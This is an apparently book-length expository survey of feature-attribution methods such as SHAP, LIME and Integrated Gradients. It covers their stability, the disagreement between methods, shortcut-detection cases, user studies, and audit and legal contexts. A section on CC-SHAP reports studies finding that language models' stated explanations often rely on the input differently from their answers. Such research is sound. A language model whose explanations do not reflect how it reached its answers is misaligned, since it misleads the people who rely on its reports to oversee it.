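The score for "good" is $\tfrac12(0.9-0.5) + \tfrac12(0.1-0.4) = 0.05$, and the score for "not" is $\tfrac12(0.4-0.5)+\tfrac12(0.1-0.9) = -0.45$. The chart shows that "not" lowers the probability and "good" raises it slightly. It doesn't show that "not" has almost no effect without "good", or that "good" has opposite effects with and without "not". Ordinary grammar produces reversals like this, so the problem arises more often in text than in a table of loan data.

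Masked sentences are also off-distribution, so training on fluent text doesn't determine how a model should respond to "film ___ good". A gap differs from an absent word because the model may predict what belongs there. Deleting the word instead produces a different sentence, which may be fluent and have the opposite meaning.

### Comparing an answer with its stated explanation

Language models can also explain their answers in words, but these explanations may have little to do with how the model reached the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, compare the two using token-level SHAP scores. Their measure, CC-SHAP, works in four steps.

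1. Compute each input token's SHAP score for the model's answer.
2. Do the same for every token of the model's explanation.
3. Divide each list by the sum of its absolute scores, so that the lists are comparable, and average the lists for the explanation.
4. Compare the answer's list with the explanation's average list using cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are proportional and −1 if they are exact opposites.

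For example, if three input tokens have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1 for the answer and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the explanation, CC-SHAP is about 0.20. The explanation depends mostly on the third token, which counted slightly against the answer.

Parcalabescu and Frank state that CC-SHAP measures self-consistency, not faithfulness. It does not check whether the explanation is true. A model could reject an applicant because of a low income and then write that the income was too high. The decision and the explanation could both depend on the same token, so CC-SHAP could be close to 1. The model could also produce its answers and explanations through entirely separate internal mechanisms that happen to respond to the same words.

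They regard similar contributions as necessary for a faithful explanation, but that may be too strict. In a multiple-choice question, the probability of answering "B" depends heavily on the tokens that label the options, which an accurate explanation of the reasoning might not need. A low CC-SHAP is therefore a reason to examine an explanation more closely, but it doesn't prove that the explanation is false. Because the measure relies on masking, it also has all of masking's problems.

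The researchers tested 11 open models on five tasks, with 100 examples of each. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 scored −0.11 when it explained its answer afterwards, and the version trained for chat scored 0.13. The corresponding scores for Mistral were −0.08 and 0.18. Average scores across the three tasks in the main comparison ranged from −0.21 to 0.35, so even the most consistent models used the input quite differently for answers and explanations. Model size had no clear effect on the scores.

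Other tests of stated explanations edit the model's input or its written reasoning and check how the answer changes. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that these tests also measure self-consistency. In their experiments, the share of LLaMA 2's explanations rated faithful on a single task ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2 scored 100% on a test that suggests a wrong answer to the model and 0% on one that replaces its reasoning with dots. Neither change affected its answers, which counts as a success in the first test and a failure in the second. CC-SHAP gave GPT-2 a score of 0.00 for explanations written before the answer.

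CC-SHAP took about four minutes per example and needs the model's output probabilities, which companies often don't provide for models that run only on their own servers. All 11 models date from 2023 or earlier, so these figures are weak evidence about the language models people use in 2026.

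## Whether scores survive retraining, re-encoding and a change of method

Researchers also check whether the scores stay the same when an apparently harmless detail changes, which is easier than checking faithfulness. They can run the same software twice, retrain the model, encode a feature differently or switch attribution methods. A change in the scores is evidence of a mistake only if both sets of scores were meant to measure the same thing.

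### Running the same software twice

The model, the input and the background data determine the exact Shapley values. If two runs of KernelSHAP share all three but give different values, at least one run has the wrong values.

The AND model illustrates the size of the error. Permutation sampling, as Sarpong and Commey call it, estimates Shapley values by averaging each feature's marginal contribution over random orders of the features. At the input (1,1), each order gives 1 to whichever feature arrives last and 0 to the other, while the exact scores are both 1/2. With $m$ random orders, the standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.05 for 100 orders and half that for 400. One run could easily give 0.54 and 0.46 and the next 0.47 and 0.53, which reverses the ranking of two equally important features.

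For this model, two orders are enough to get 1/2 and 1/2 if we follow each order with its reverse, because each feature then arrives last exactly once. Reversing orders this way gives exact scores whenever features interact only in pairs. KernelSHAP has a similar option, called paired sampling, which evaluates each sampled set of features together with the set of all the others. *PolySHAP* (2026) explains why paired sampling works so well in practice. It adds interaction terms to KernelSHAP's regression and proves that paired KernelSHAP is equivalent to a regression with a term for every pair of features.

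Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, changed how often KernelSHAP draws feature sets of each size. With ten features, KernelSHAP draws sets of one feature almost three times as often as sets of five, which they describe as a heuristic choice. They worked out how much each set can influence the regression and found that KernelSHAP should draw every size equally often. Their version, Leverage SHAP, had about 50% less error on average than the optimised KernelSHAP in the SHAP software, which already uses paired sampling.

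They also prove that the number of sets it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of features. With that many sets, the squared error of the fitted regression will probably be at most $1+\epsilon$ times the smallest possible. If the features don't interact, the smallest possible error is zero and the estimated scores are exact. The more the features interact, the weaker the guarantee for a given number of sets.

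The error disappears once the software has evaluated every set of features. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) uses the finite number of sets to estimate how much error remains, so an analyst can put error bars on the scores.

Hwang and colleagues also redrew the background data in their repeated runs. On a credit table small enough for KernelSHAP to evaluate every set of features, two explanations of a neural network's prediction had different top features 42.9% of the time. On the German loan data, where KernelSHAP evaluated only a small fraction of the sets, the top feature stayed first in about 96% of runs. Evaluating only some of the sets therefore doesn't necessarily change which feature ranks first.

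Lower ranks are less stable. On the same loan data, the top three features differed by more than a reference level in 28% of comparisons, although the scores barely changed. A small error is enough to swap features whose scores are close. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread over several runs, which would show readers that such features are practically tied.

### Retraining the model

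If someone retrains a model with a different random seed, exact scores can change as well. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, in the preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average absolute SHAP score. They define three properties:

- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a higher importance.
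- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- It is *complete* if it puts every pair of features in some order, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of SHAP scores, which is about their sum.)

Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, and training can produce one model that relies more on income and another that relies more on the debt ratio. A complete ranking has to put one above the other, say income. A stable ranking has to keep that order for both models, but a faithful ranking has to put the debt ratio higher for the second model. So no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

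That is the whole proof, and Caraker and colleagues say they deliberately kept it simple. It doesn't use Shapley values, so it applies to any way of measuring importance. The result is less surprising than the word "impossibility" suggests. If two models rely on different features, a faithful explanation has to change between them, so a list that must stay the same can't match both. Caraker and colleagues say the theorem is not a criticism of SHAP, which correctly computes the Shapley values of each model.

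If two features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, each should rank higher in about half of the retrained models. In a widely used breast cancer dataset, the worst perimeter and worst area of tumour cells have a correlation of 0.98. Their order flipped at a rate of 48% across 50 models, so a study that trained one model and called perimeter the more important predictor would be reporting a ranking that came from the choice of random seed.

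Features have to be both correlated and similarly important to swap places in the ranking. On loan records from Lending Club, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86 but never came close to swapping, because age contributed about three times as much. In artificial credit data, income and credit score had a correlation of 0.98 and never swapped, while income and the debt ratio, with a correlation of 0.99, swapped 8% of the time. The preprint's abstract says that ranking correlated features "reduces to a coin flip", but doesn't mention that the features must also be similarly important.

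### What the survey of 77 datasets counted

Caraker and colleagues used XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, to train 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, with a different seed each time. For every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, they counted how many of the 20 models ranked the two in the less common order. They classed a dataset as unstable if more than 10% of the models did this for at least one pair. By this definition, 52 of the 77 datasets (68%) were unstable.

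A dataset counts as unstable if even one pair of features swaps order, whether or not either feature is important, and datasets with more features have many more pairs. The share of datasets that were unstable was 35% among those with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest. The share of unstable pairs better shows how much of a ranking one can trust. In a separate comparison, 168 of 435 pairs were unstable for the breast cancer data, 10 of 91 for a table of adults' incomes and 1 of 28 for Californian house prices.

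The preprint calls 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models will often miss a pair that truly swaps 10% of the time. It gives the chance of detecting such a pair as 60% in one place and 32% in another. The right figure is 32%, because the survey required more than 10% of the models to disagree with the rest. That means at least three of the 20, which would happen about 32% of the time. The 60% figure corresponds to at least two models disagreeing, which would happen about 61% of the time.

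But chance can also push a dataset over the threshold. A pair that truly swaps only 5% of the time has a 7.5% chance of doing so in at least three of 20 models. If a dataset had 20 such pairs and they behaved independently, the chance that at least one would cross the threshold is

$$1 - 0.925^{20} \approx 0.79.$$

Real pairs aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that 68% could be too high as well as too low. The survey is good evidence that some reordering is common in public benchmark tables, but not that most of a typical ranking is unreliable.

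XGBoost's settings make each tree use a random part of the rows and columns, which accounts for only some of the instability. With that feature switched off, 50 models with different seeds were identical. But training each model on a different 80% of the rows still left 45 pairs unstable, compared with 67 under the usual settings. A developer who fixes the seed will get the same ranking every time, but slightly different data could still have produced another one.

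Differences between models can also change the explanation for a decision about an individual. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. The top reason for rejection varied between models for 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants.

### Averaging over many models

The proposed solution, DASH, is to train many models, compute each feature's average absolute SHAP score in each, and average the results. Features that the average can't separate count as tied, so the ranking doesn't order every pair. In tests on artificial data, single models ranked correlated pairs in conflicting orders 16% to 19% of the time, compared with 3% to 4% for averages over 25 models. Resampling the data used to explain a single model made no difference, because the disagreement was between models.

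The number of models needed depends on how similar the features are. Let $\Delta$ be the average difference in importance between two features across models, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that difference. Averaging $M$ models reduces the noise to $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$. To keep the chance of the wrong order below 5%, the average difference has to be at least 1.645 times the remaining noise, which gives

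$$M \ge 1.645^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

For perimeter and area in the breast cancer data, $\Delta/\sigma$ is about 0.15, so the formula gives about 120 models. If $\Delta$ is zero, no number of models is enough to rank one feature above the other, and a tie is the right answer.

Scores averaged across retrained models can show a researcher which features tend to matter in this kind of model, but they can be wrong about the particular model a lender uses. If two models each use a different copy of the same income column, the average gives each copy half of the importance, which describes neither model. An engineer checking one of them needs that model's own scores, even if retraining would change them.

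The conflict disappears if the lender also averages the models' predictions and bases its decisions on that average. By the additivity axiom, averaging the models' signed SHAP scores then gives the exact scores of the combined model. DASH instead leaves the model in use unchanged and averages absolute scores, so a lender that adopts it still needs ordinary SHAP scores to explain a decision.

### Recording a feature in a different form

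In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether people in Virginia earn more than \$50,000. For one person, age had the largest SHAP score. They then sorted ages into 12 equal-width ranges and replaced each age with the median of its range. Age fell to fifth place for the same person and model.

The scores of a fixed model can change because the model receives different inputs. Suppose a linear model adds 0.1 for each year of age, the applicant is 30 and the average age in the background data is 45. Her age scores $0.1 \times (30-45) = -1.5$. If the analyst records everyone under 50 as 40 and the background average stays at 45, her age scores $0.1 \times (40-45) = -0.5$. This is the correct score for a 40-year-old, so it is wrong for the applicant if the lender's model used her exact age to make its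 decision.

Changing the form of a feature doesn't change the SHAP scores if no information is lost. If an analyst stores heights in centimetres instead of inches and converts them back before running the model, the output is the same for every set of known features, so the SHAP scores are too.

Merging categories can remove nearly all of a feature's score. In data on public health insurance, Hwang, Bell and colleagues combined White and Black people into a single category, again without retraining the model, and the importance of race fell close to zero. This is probably because most people in the table then had the same recorded race, so when SHAP replaced a person's race with the value from a background record, the value usually stayed the same and the model's output didn't change.

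They tested whether the new scores still added up to the model's original decision. When the categories of race were merged, the scores did so for at least 98% of people. But SHAP scores always add up to the output for the input that the software was given, so the check shows only that the altered record gets the same decision, not that race plays the same part in it.

In other experiments, age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking. The table has eight features, so a shift that large is possible only because the software splits categories such as occupation into separate yes/no columns and ranks each one. Hwang, Bell and colleagues also trained a new model for each way of recording age, so the shifts combine the effects of re-encoding and retraining. A model that sees only five age groups can't distinguish ages within a group. If it therefore relies less on age, a lower score may be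 accurate.

### Switching to another method

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Almost all said that the raw numbers from different methods aren't comparable. They considered methods to disagree when they picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs.

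Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. They used enough samples for the results to settle, so the differences they found aren't due to sampling error.

On a table of criminal defendants with seven features, the methods agreed most on which features belonged in the top five. High agreement on this measure is easy to reach, because two random choices of five features out of seven overlap by 71% on average. Agreement was much worse for a network that classifies news articles. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same rank in both lists. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored the same patches, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had one of 0.001 over individual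 pixels.

For the defendants, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with Gradient × Input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly. A linear model shows why. For $f = 3a + 2b$ at $a = 1$, $b = 5$, with a baseline of zero, the gradients are 3 and 2, while Integrated Gradients gives scores of 3 and 10. The gradients rank $a$ first because the output is more sensitive to it, while Integrated Gradients ranks $b$ first because $b$ accounts for more of the output's difference from the baseline. Both rankings are correct, and the choice between them depends on what one wants to find out.

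Signs can differ for the same reason. One data scientist saw one explanation in which a bankruptcy contributed positively to a loan denial and another in which it contributed negatively, and said the prediction could be trusted only with the first. But a feature can have a positive slope and still get a negative SHAP score if its value is below the background average. The data scientist chose the more plausible explanation, which may not be the more faithful one.

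When explanations disagree, people often seem to lack a principled way to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that included it. The study was small, and Krishna and colleagues selected the examples to show different levels of agreement. Participants also had no particular use for the explanations, so "it depends", one of the permitted answers, may have been the best response.

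Agreement between methods is not strong evidence of accuracy either. LIME and KernelSHAP, for example, both run the model on partly masked photographs, so they can make the same errors.

Hwang and colleagues later made similar comparisons between repeated runs of SHAP. They based their study on Krishna and colleagues' finding that practitioners care mostly about the top of the list. Their results mean that some apparent disagreement between SHAP and another method could be variation between SHAP runs, so an analyst should rerun each method before comparing them.

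### A score for reliability

In February 2026, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, proposed a way to put several kinds of stability on one scale. Their Explanation Reliability Index makes many small changes of one type and measures how far the list of scores moves on average. If this average distance is $\Delta$, the index is

$$\mathrm{ERI} = \frac{1}{1+\Delta}.$$

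This measure equals 1 if the attribution scores never change and approaches 0 as they change more. Separate versions cover noise in the input, redundant features, changes to the model, shifts in the data, and the passage of time for models that process sequences. Reporting these separately is useful because a developer would respond differently to score changes caused by noisy inputs than to those caused by retraining.

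The index depends on the units of the predictions, so its values are comparable between models only if the developer first puts the scores on a common scale. For example, if the scores of a house-price model move by \$1,000 on average, the index is about 0.001 when prices are in dollars and 0.5 when they are in thousands of dollars.

The test for redundant features also assumes a particular way of treating copies. It removes the copy's score and compares what remains with the explanation for a single merged feature. For the model $(a+b)/2$, where $a$ and $b$ are always equal, interventional SHAP gives each feature 1/2 at the input (1,1) with a background average of 0. A merged feature would score 1. Removing the score for $b$ leaves 1/2, so SHAP fails, even though its scores correctly show that the model uses both columns equally. SHAP would pass if the test added the two scores instead.

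Sengupta and colleagues say that the index complements measures of faithfulness and isn't meant to replace them. It couldn't replace them, because a program that printed the same list of scores for every model and every input would get a perfect 1. Their own comparison also shows this limit. Mutual information and HSIC, two statistical measures of how strongly a feature and the output are related across a whole dataset, were consistently more reliable than SHAP and gradient methods, even though neither explains individual predictions. The comparison includes them only as a reference.

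Scores can also be unstable because they are faithful. Suppose a model outputs 1, for approval, if an applicant earns at least \$50,000 and 0 otherwise, and half of the background records are above that line. Income then gets a score of −0.5 for someone who earns \$49,999 and +0.5 for someone who earns \$50,001. Both scores are exact. They differ because the model treats the two applicants differently, so a method that gave income a score of 0 for both would be stable but wrong.

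## What users learn from attributions, and what they have found with them

An attribution that fails some of these tests can still be useful if it leads someone to a flaw they can confirm in another way. Researchers have found real flaws in image models this way. But when other researchers gave data scientists SHAP charts, the data scientists missed most of the planted errors. Many business papers also use SHAP to draw conclusions that the scores can't support.

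### A source tag on photographs of horses

Clever Hans was a horse who became a scientific sensation around 1900 for supposedly being able to count. Researchers now use his name for models that reach the right answers through accidental correlations. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found an example in a widely used collection of photographs. They compared a neural network with an older kind of classifier, which summarises small patches of an image as a long list of numbers called a Fisher vector. The two recognised horses about equally well (average precision was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older classifier), so the test results gave no reason to suspect a problem.

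The researchers explained both models with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's output back through its layers until each pixel has a score. The scores add up to the output. The heat maps highlighted the horse and rider for the network, but the lower left corner for the older classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag in that corner. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the tags were there because the collection's creators had downloaded the images automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

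Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the photographs. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the older classifier predicted a horse.

The edits prove that the classifier relied on the tag. The heat map alone could not have proved this, because Adebayo and colleagues found that maps can also highlight a tag that a network doesn't use. But the map showed the researchers which small part of the image to edit. The tag can't account for most of the classifier's success, since four-fifths of the horse photographs didn't have one. On many of those, the maps highlighted hurdles and other signs of a horse show.

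The neural network also used a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their borders. The padding on pictures of aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 kinds of object, and noticed it only after a program had sorted the maps into groups of similar ones. They then changed the padding method, which strongly affected the network's output.

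### Letters on chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks to find out what such networks learn. One of their training sets, like those in the earlier studies, took its positive and negative images from different sources. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific papers and websites, and the negative ones from a single American hospital, so a network could get the right answers by recognising where an image came from.

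The first sign of a problem came from an ordinary test, in which the networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. To find out why, the researchers used Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines. The heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows, image edges and the area around the shoulders.

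DeGrave and colleagues tested the letters by swapping them between a positive X-ray and a negative one. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image, dividing the odds by about 280. Because any unnatural edit might disturb a network, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their p-values imply that none of the random swaps lowered the positive image's odds by more than the letters did, and that only four raised the negative image's odds by more.

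They tested the shoulders in a similar way. In positive X-rays the shoulders tended to appear at the top of the image, so they moved the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners. This multiplied the predicted odds by about 700, again more than almost all random patches did.

As with the horses, the maps suggested what to edit, and the proof came from the edits. A feature that the model uses can still score zero, so DeGrave and colleagues go too far when they describe methods like Expected Gradients as guaranteed to give importance to important pixels. The maps also highlighted the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, but these two edits didn't cover those areas, so it is less certain that the networks relied on them.

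Testing the networks at other hospitals could also miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from both sets of hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the test. A heat map might not reveal this either, because signs of a patient's sex may be spread over much of the image.

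### Why two successes don't give a success rate

These cases show that attributions can help experts find shortcuts, but not how often they do. Working that out would require counting the shortcuts that attributions missed, and nobody has a list of those for the models people use. Researchers also have more reason to publish a surprising discovery than a heat map that revealed nothing or made them suspect a harmless tag. The aeroplane padding is an unusual recorded miss, and we know about it only because the same researchers later tried another method.

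Experiments with planted features don't have this problem, because the researchers know what the model should have learned. The results of these experiments were much more mixed. The letters and source tags were also visible objects that a person could recognise at once, like the watermarks on which SHAP did best in those experiments. Neither discovery used SHAP, and both were made by specialists who then tested what they saw in the maps.

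### Whether data scientists notice planted errors

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use attribution charts. Each received a table of people's incomes and a model trained on it. Five had SHAP charts, and six had charts from a generalized additive model, or GAM, which show the model's own curves. The researchers had altered the data to imitate common mistakes. For example, they changed the recorded age to 38 for 10% of the people who earned more than \$50,000, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average. The model therefore predicted unusually high incomes at age 38.

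The researchers asked about six issues and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. The 11 participants noticed 2.5 of the issues on average. Four noticed the problem with age, and only one noticed that the table had three names for the same kind of federal job. Yet the participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

One SHAP user compared average incomes in the data with what SHAP showed about age, saw that they matched, and concluded, "All's good!" They matched because the data contained an error that the model had learned. The chart was faithful to the model in this respect, so a more accurate attribution method wouldn't have stopped the user from taking evidence of a problem as reassurance.

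Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. About half saw the real charts, and the others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features seemed the most important. People who saw the false charts were less confident that the model was reasonable. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how reasonable they found the explanations, how often they voiced suspicions, or how ready they thought the model was for use. One person who saw a false SHAP chart wrote that it made "actual sense" for marriage, a college education and white race to indicate a high income. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned about this risk of explanations that are plausible but unfaithful.

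Among participants using either SHAP or GAMs, only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores in a chart of a single prediction meant, and 54.6% didn't understand them at all. SHAP users did worse than GAM users on questions about reading the charts, but the two groups also saw different models, which may partly explain the gap. Participants with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

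### An experiment with a comparison group

Everyone in the 2020 study had attribution charts. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) included a group without them in a preregistered experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about a model that classified people by income, such as which feature they would remove and why the model had misclassified someone.

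| Setup | People | Correct answers | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made charts | 25 | 59.2% | 19.7 |
| GAM charts | 24 | 44.2% | 3.9 |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 42.4% | 4.6 |
| Interactive tool with a GAM | 22 | 40.9% | 3.3 |
| Interactive tool with SHAP | 23 | 41.7% | 4.6 |

Each question had five possible answers, and the researchers counted two as correct, so someone who guessed every time would score 40% on average. None of the groups with charts or interactive tools did much better.

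Kaur and colleagues think the charts encouraged people to settle for an answer that seemed good enough. They had designed three of the five options to seem plausible, and only one of those three was correct. Of the SHAP group's 125 answers, 69 were from the three plausible options, 32 were the other correct option, and 24 were the remaining option, which was wrong. Random guessing would give about 75, 25 and 25. So the SHAP group answered roughly as if they had learned almost nothing from the charts, although the researchers report that the wrong answers often matched what stood out visually.

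The comparison group could open hints that included code for measuring feature importance and, for one question, the same kind of chart that the other groups saw, so the experiment doesn't show that people do better with no explanations at all. This group opened an average of 3.1 hints, compared with 1.5 in the SHAP group, and was more likely to read documentation and write its own code. The results suggest that people learned more when they had to investigate the model themselves than when they received finished charts, though the comparison group's extra 15 minutes may explain much of the difference.

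One of the questions was which change would make the model predict a high income for a particular person. SHAP scores aren't designed to show this. The researchers illustrate the mistake of using them this way with a model of who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. The model predicts that a 37-year-old first-class passenger survived, and changing the age to 70 doesn't reverse the prediction, although it seems likely to.

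People with charts or interactive tools were also more confident in their answers than the comparison group, although they were wrong more often. So studies of whether users trust or like an explanation measure its plausibility, but can't show whether it taught them anything true about the model.

### Reading SHAP scores as facts about the world

Many researchers use SHAP to study customers or companies rather than the model itself. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 150 business papers published since 2018 that used SHAP or LIME to explain a model. They judged that 42% drew conclusions about the data from the explanations, and that the wording of another 15% was ambiguous. For example, one paper claimed to have found what makes hotel guests satisfied and advised managers to plan their services accordingly. Clear misuse was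 about as common in leading journals as in the whole collection, since these journals published 76% of the papers with clear misuse and 73% of all the papers.

A conclusion of this kind requires that the model has learned the true relationship, that the explanation describes the model correctly, and that the score measures the relationship the researcher has in mind. Ragodos and colleagues used 5,000 simulated loan applications to show how this can go wrong. They decided each application by their own rule, a weighted sum of ten features plus random noise. Credit score had the largest weight, late payments counted against an applicant, and being married helped slightly. They then trained a neural network that predicted the decisions with 86% accuracy.

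One approved applicant, called John, is married and has no late payments. SHAP gave late payments the largest positive score and marriage the largest negative one. Someone who read these scores as facts about lending would conclude that late payments help applicants and marriage hurts them, both the opposite of the rule.

The two errors have different causes. The average applicant has 12 late payments and John has none, so the linear formula correctly gives him a positive score for late payments. The mistake is to read that score as the effect of having more late payments. For marriage, an exact score for the rule would be slightly positive, because John is married and the rule gives marriage a positive weight. Either the network learned something other than the rule or SHAP described the network badly, and the chart can't show which.

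Across 100 applicants, SHAP matched the signs of the rule's weights less well than LIME did. But even exact SHAP scores for a perfect copy of the rule would have the wrong sign whenever an applicant's value for a feature was below average. Ragodos and colleagues tried dividing each score by the difference between the applicant's value and the average, which corrects the problem for linear models. This improved the results but did not remove the errors.

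Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers can use SHAP to suggest hypotheses about the data but need other methods to test them. Even a correct weight wouldn't justify the advice to hotel managers, because an association in past data doesn't show that changing a feature will change the outcome.

### Dropping a rule from a cancer trial

The cancer-trial study that Bilodeau and colleagues criticise also treated eligibility rules with Shapley values near zero as having no effect. Dropping a rule for that reason could be a mistake, as a small example shows.

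Suppose a trial has two rules, A and B, with these invented results.

| Rules applied | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8 |
| A only | 0.7 |
| B only | 0.7 |
| A and B | 0.8 |

Adding rule A first lowers the ratio by 0.1, and adding it after rule B raises the ratio by 0.1. These effects average to a Shapley value of zero, yet dropping A from a trial that uses both rules would lower the ratio from 0.8 to 0.7.

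The example doesn't show that this happened to any rule in the actual study, so the medical conclusions may still be right. Someone redesigning a trial can check a rule by recalculating the hazard ratio with only that rule removed.

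## Attributions as evidence in audits and legal disputes

Unlike most researchers, a lender that has to explain a rejection may not want to reveal what its model does, because the applicant could use that information in a complaint or a lawsuit. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) and later papers showed how to make a model that relies on a protected attribute, such as race, produce SHAP and LIME explanations in which that attribute hardly appears. Even without such manipulation, a lender can often choose a convenient explanation from several correctly computed ones.

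### Choosing among correct explanations

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative from adversarial settings. Developers debugging their own model are in a cooperative setting, where everyone gains from an accurate explanation. A bank and an applicant who suspects discrimination are in an adversarial one. The bank wants its decision to be hard to contest, and it trains the model and chooses the explanation method and the background data.

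The choice of attribution method, background data or model can change the explanation. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods, including two versions of SHAP, to one person's prediction from an income model with 12 features, and the charts differed markedly. In an artificial example with two groups of people, changing the background data from one group to the whole population moved almost all the credit from one feature to the other. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP charts could differ even when the predictions matched. A bank can therefore influence its explanations by choosing between two models that perform about equally well.

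Explanations of the form "you would have got the loan if your income had been €10,000 higher" also let the bank choose which reason to give. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 such explanations for each person, and they can all be true.

An expert witness might not be able to settle a dispute about attribution scores, as the case of the rejected Lending Club applicant shows. Her income and credit score counted against her only when she was compared with accepted applicants. If the lender submitted a chart based on all applicants and she submitted one based on accepted applicants, an expert could confirm that both were accurate. The court would still have to decide which comparison matters, and examining the model wouldn't help with that.

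Bordt and colleagues argue that the law needs explanations to be true, because a false explanation doesn't help anyone contest a decision or do better next time. But there is no single correct way to divide credit among a complicated model's features. An examiner can reject a chart that the bank miscalculated, but has no objective grounds for choosing between reasonable methods. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for adversarial settings and may even make an unjustified decision look objective.

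This is a good argument against treating a list of scores as *the* reason for a decision, but it is less persuasive against narrower statements. The claim that a particular model would have approved this applicant with €10,000 more income is either true or false, and an examiner can check it by running the model. The bank can still choose which true statements to make, but it can't defend a false one by appealing to its choice of method.

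### Checking explanations from the outside

Suppose a group of rejected applicants suspects a lender of making up its explanations. They can't run the model, but they can pool their decisions and explanations and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many cases such a group would need.

They treat an explanation for a person $x$ as a region $R_x$ around that person and a simple rule $g_x$ that should match the model $f$ within the region. For example, the lender might claim that the model rejects everyone with a similar income and similar debts. The auditor chooses an acceptable error rate $\gamma$ and tries to estimate the share of people whose explanations are wrong at least that often:

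$$L_\gamma = \Pr_{x}\Bigl[\,\Pr_{x'}\bigl(g_x(x') \neq f(x') \,\big|\, x' \in R_x\bigr) \ge \gamma\Bigr].$$

To check one explanation, the auditor needs decisions about other people in the same region. Suppose the region covers a range of values for each of 20 independent features, and half the population falls within each range. About one person in a million falls within all 20, so a million pooled decisions would include about one other person from the region.

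Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that combining weak evidence from many regions doesn't always make up for this. If the smallest region contains a fraction $\lambda$ of the population, then for any auditing procedure that uses fewer than roughly $1/\lambda$ decisions, there is a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. The explanations in the proof are very simple. According to each one, everyone in a box-shaped region gets the same decision. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also prove that a number of decisions proportional to $1/\lambda$ is enough, though the number grows as the auditor demands more precision.

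Auditing would be easier if each explanation covered a larger region, but accurate explanations may not be able to do so. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three concentric spheres. The model puts the middle sphere in one class and the other two in the other. At any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation of a ball-shaped region either misclassifies at least a sixth of the people in it or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one person in a billion.

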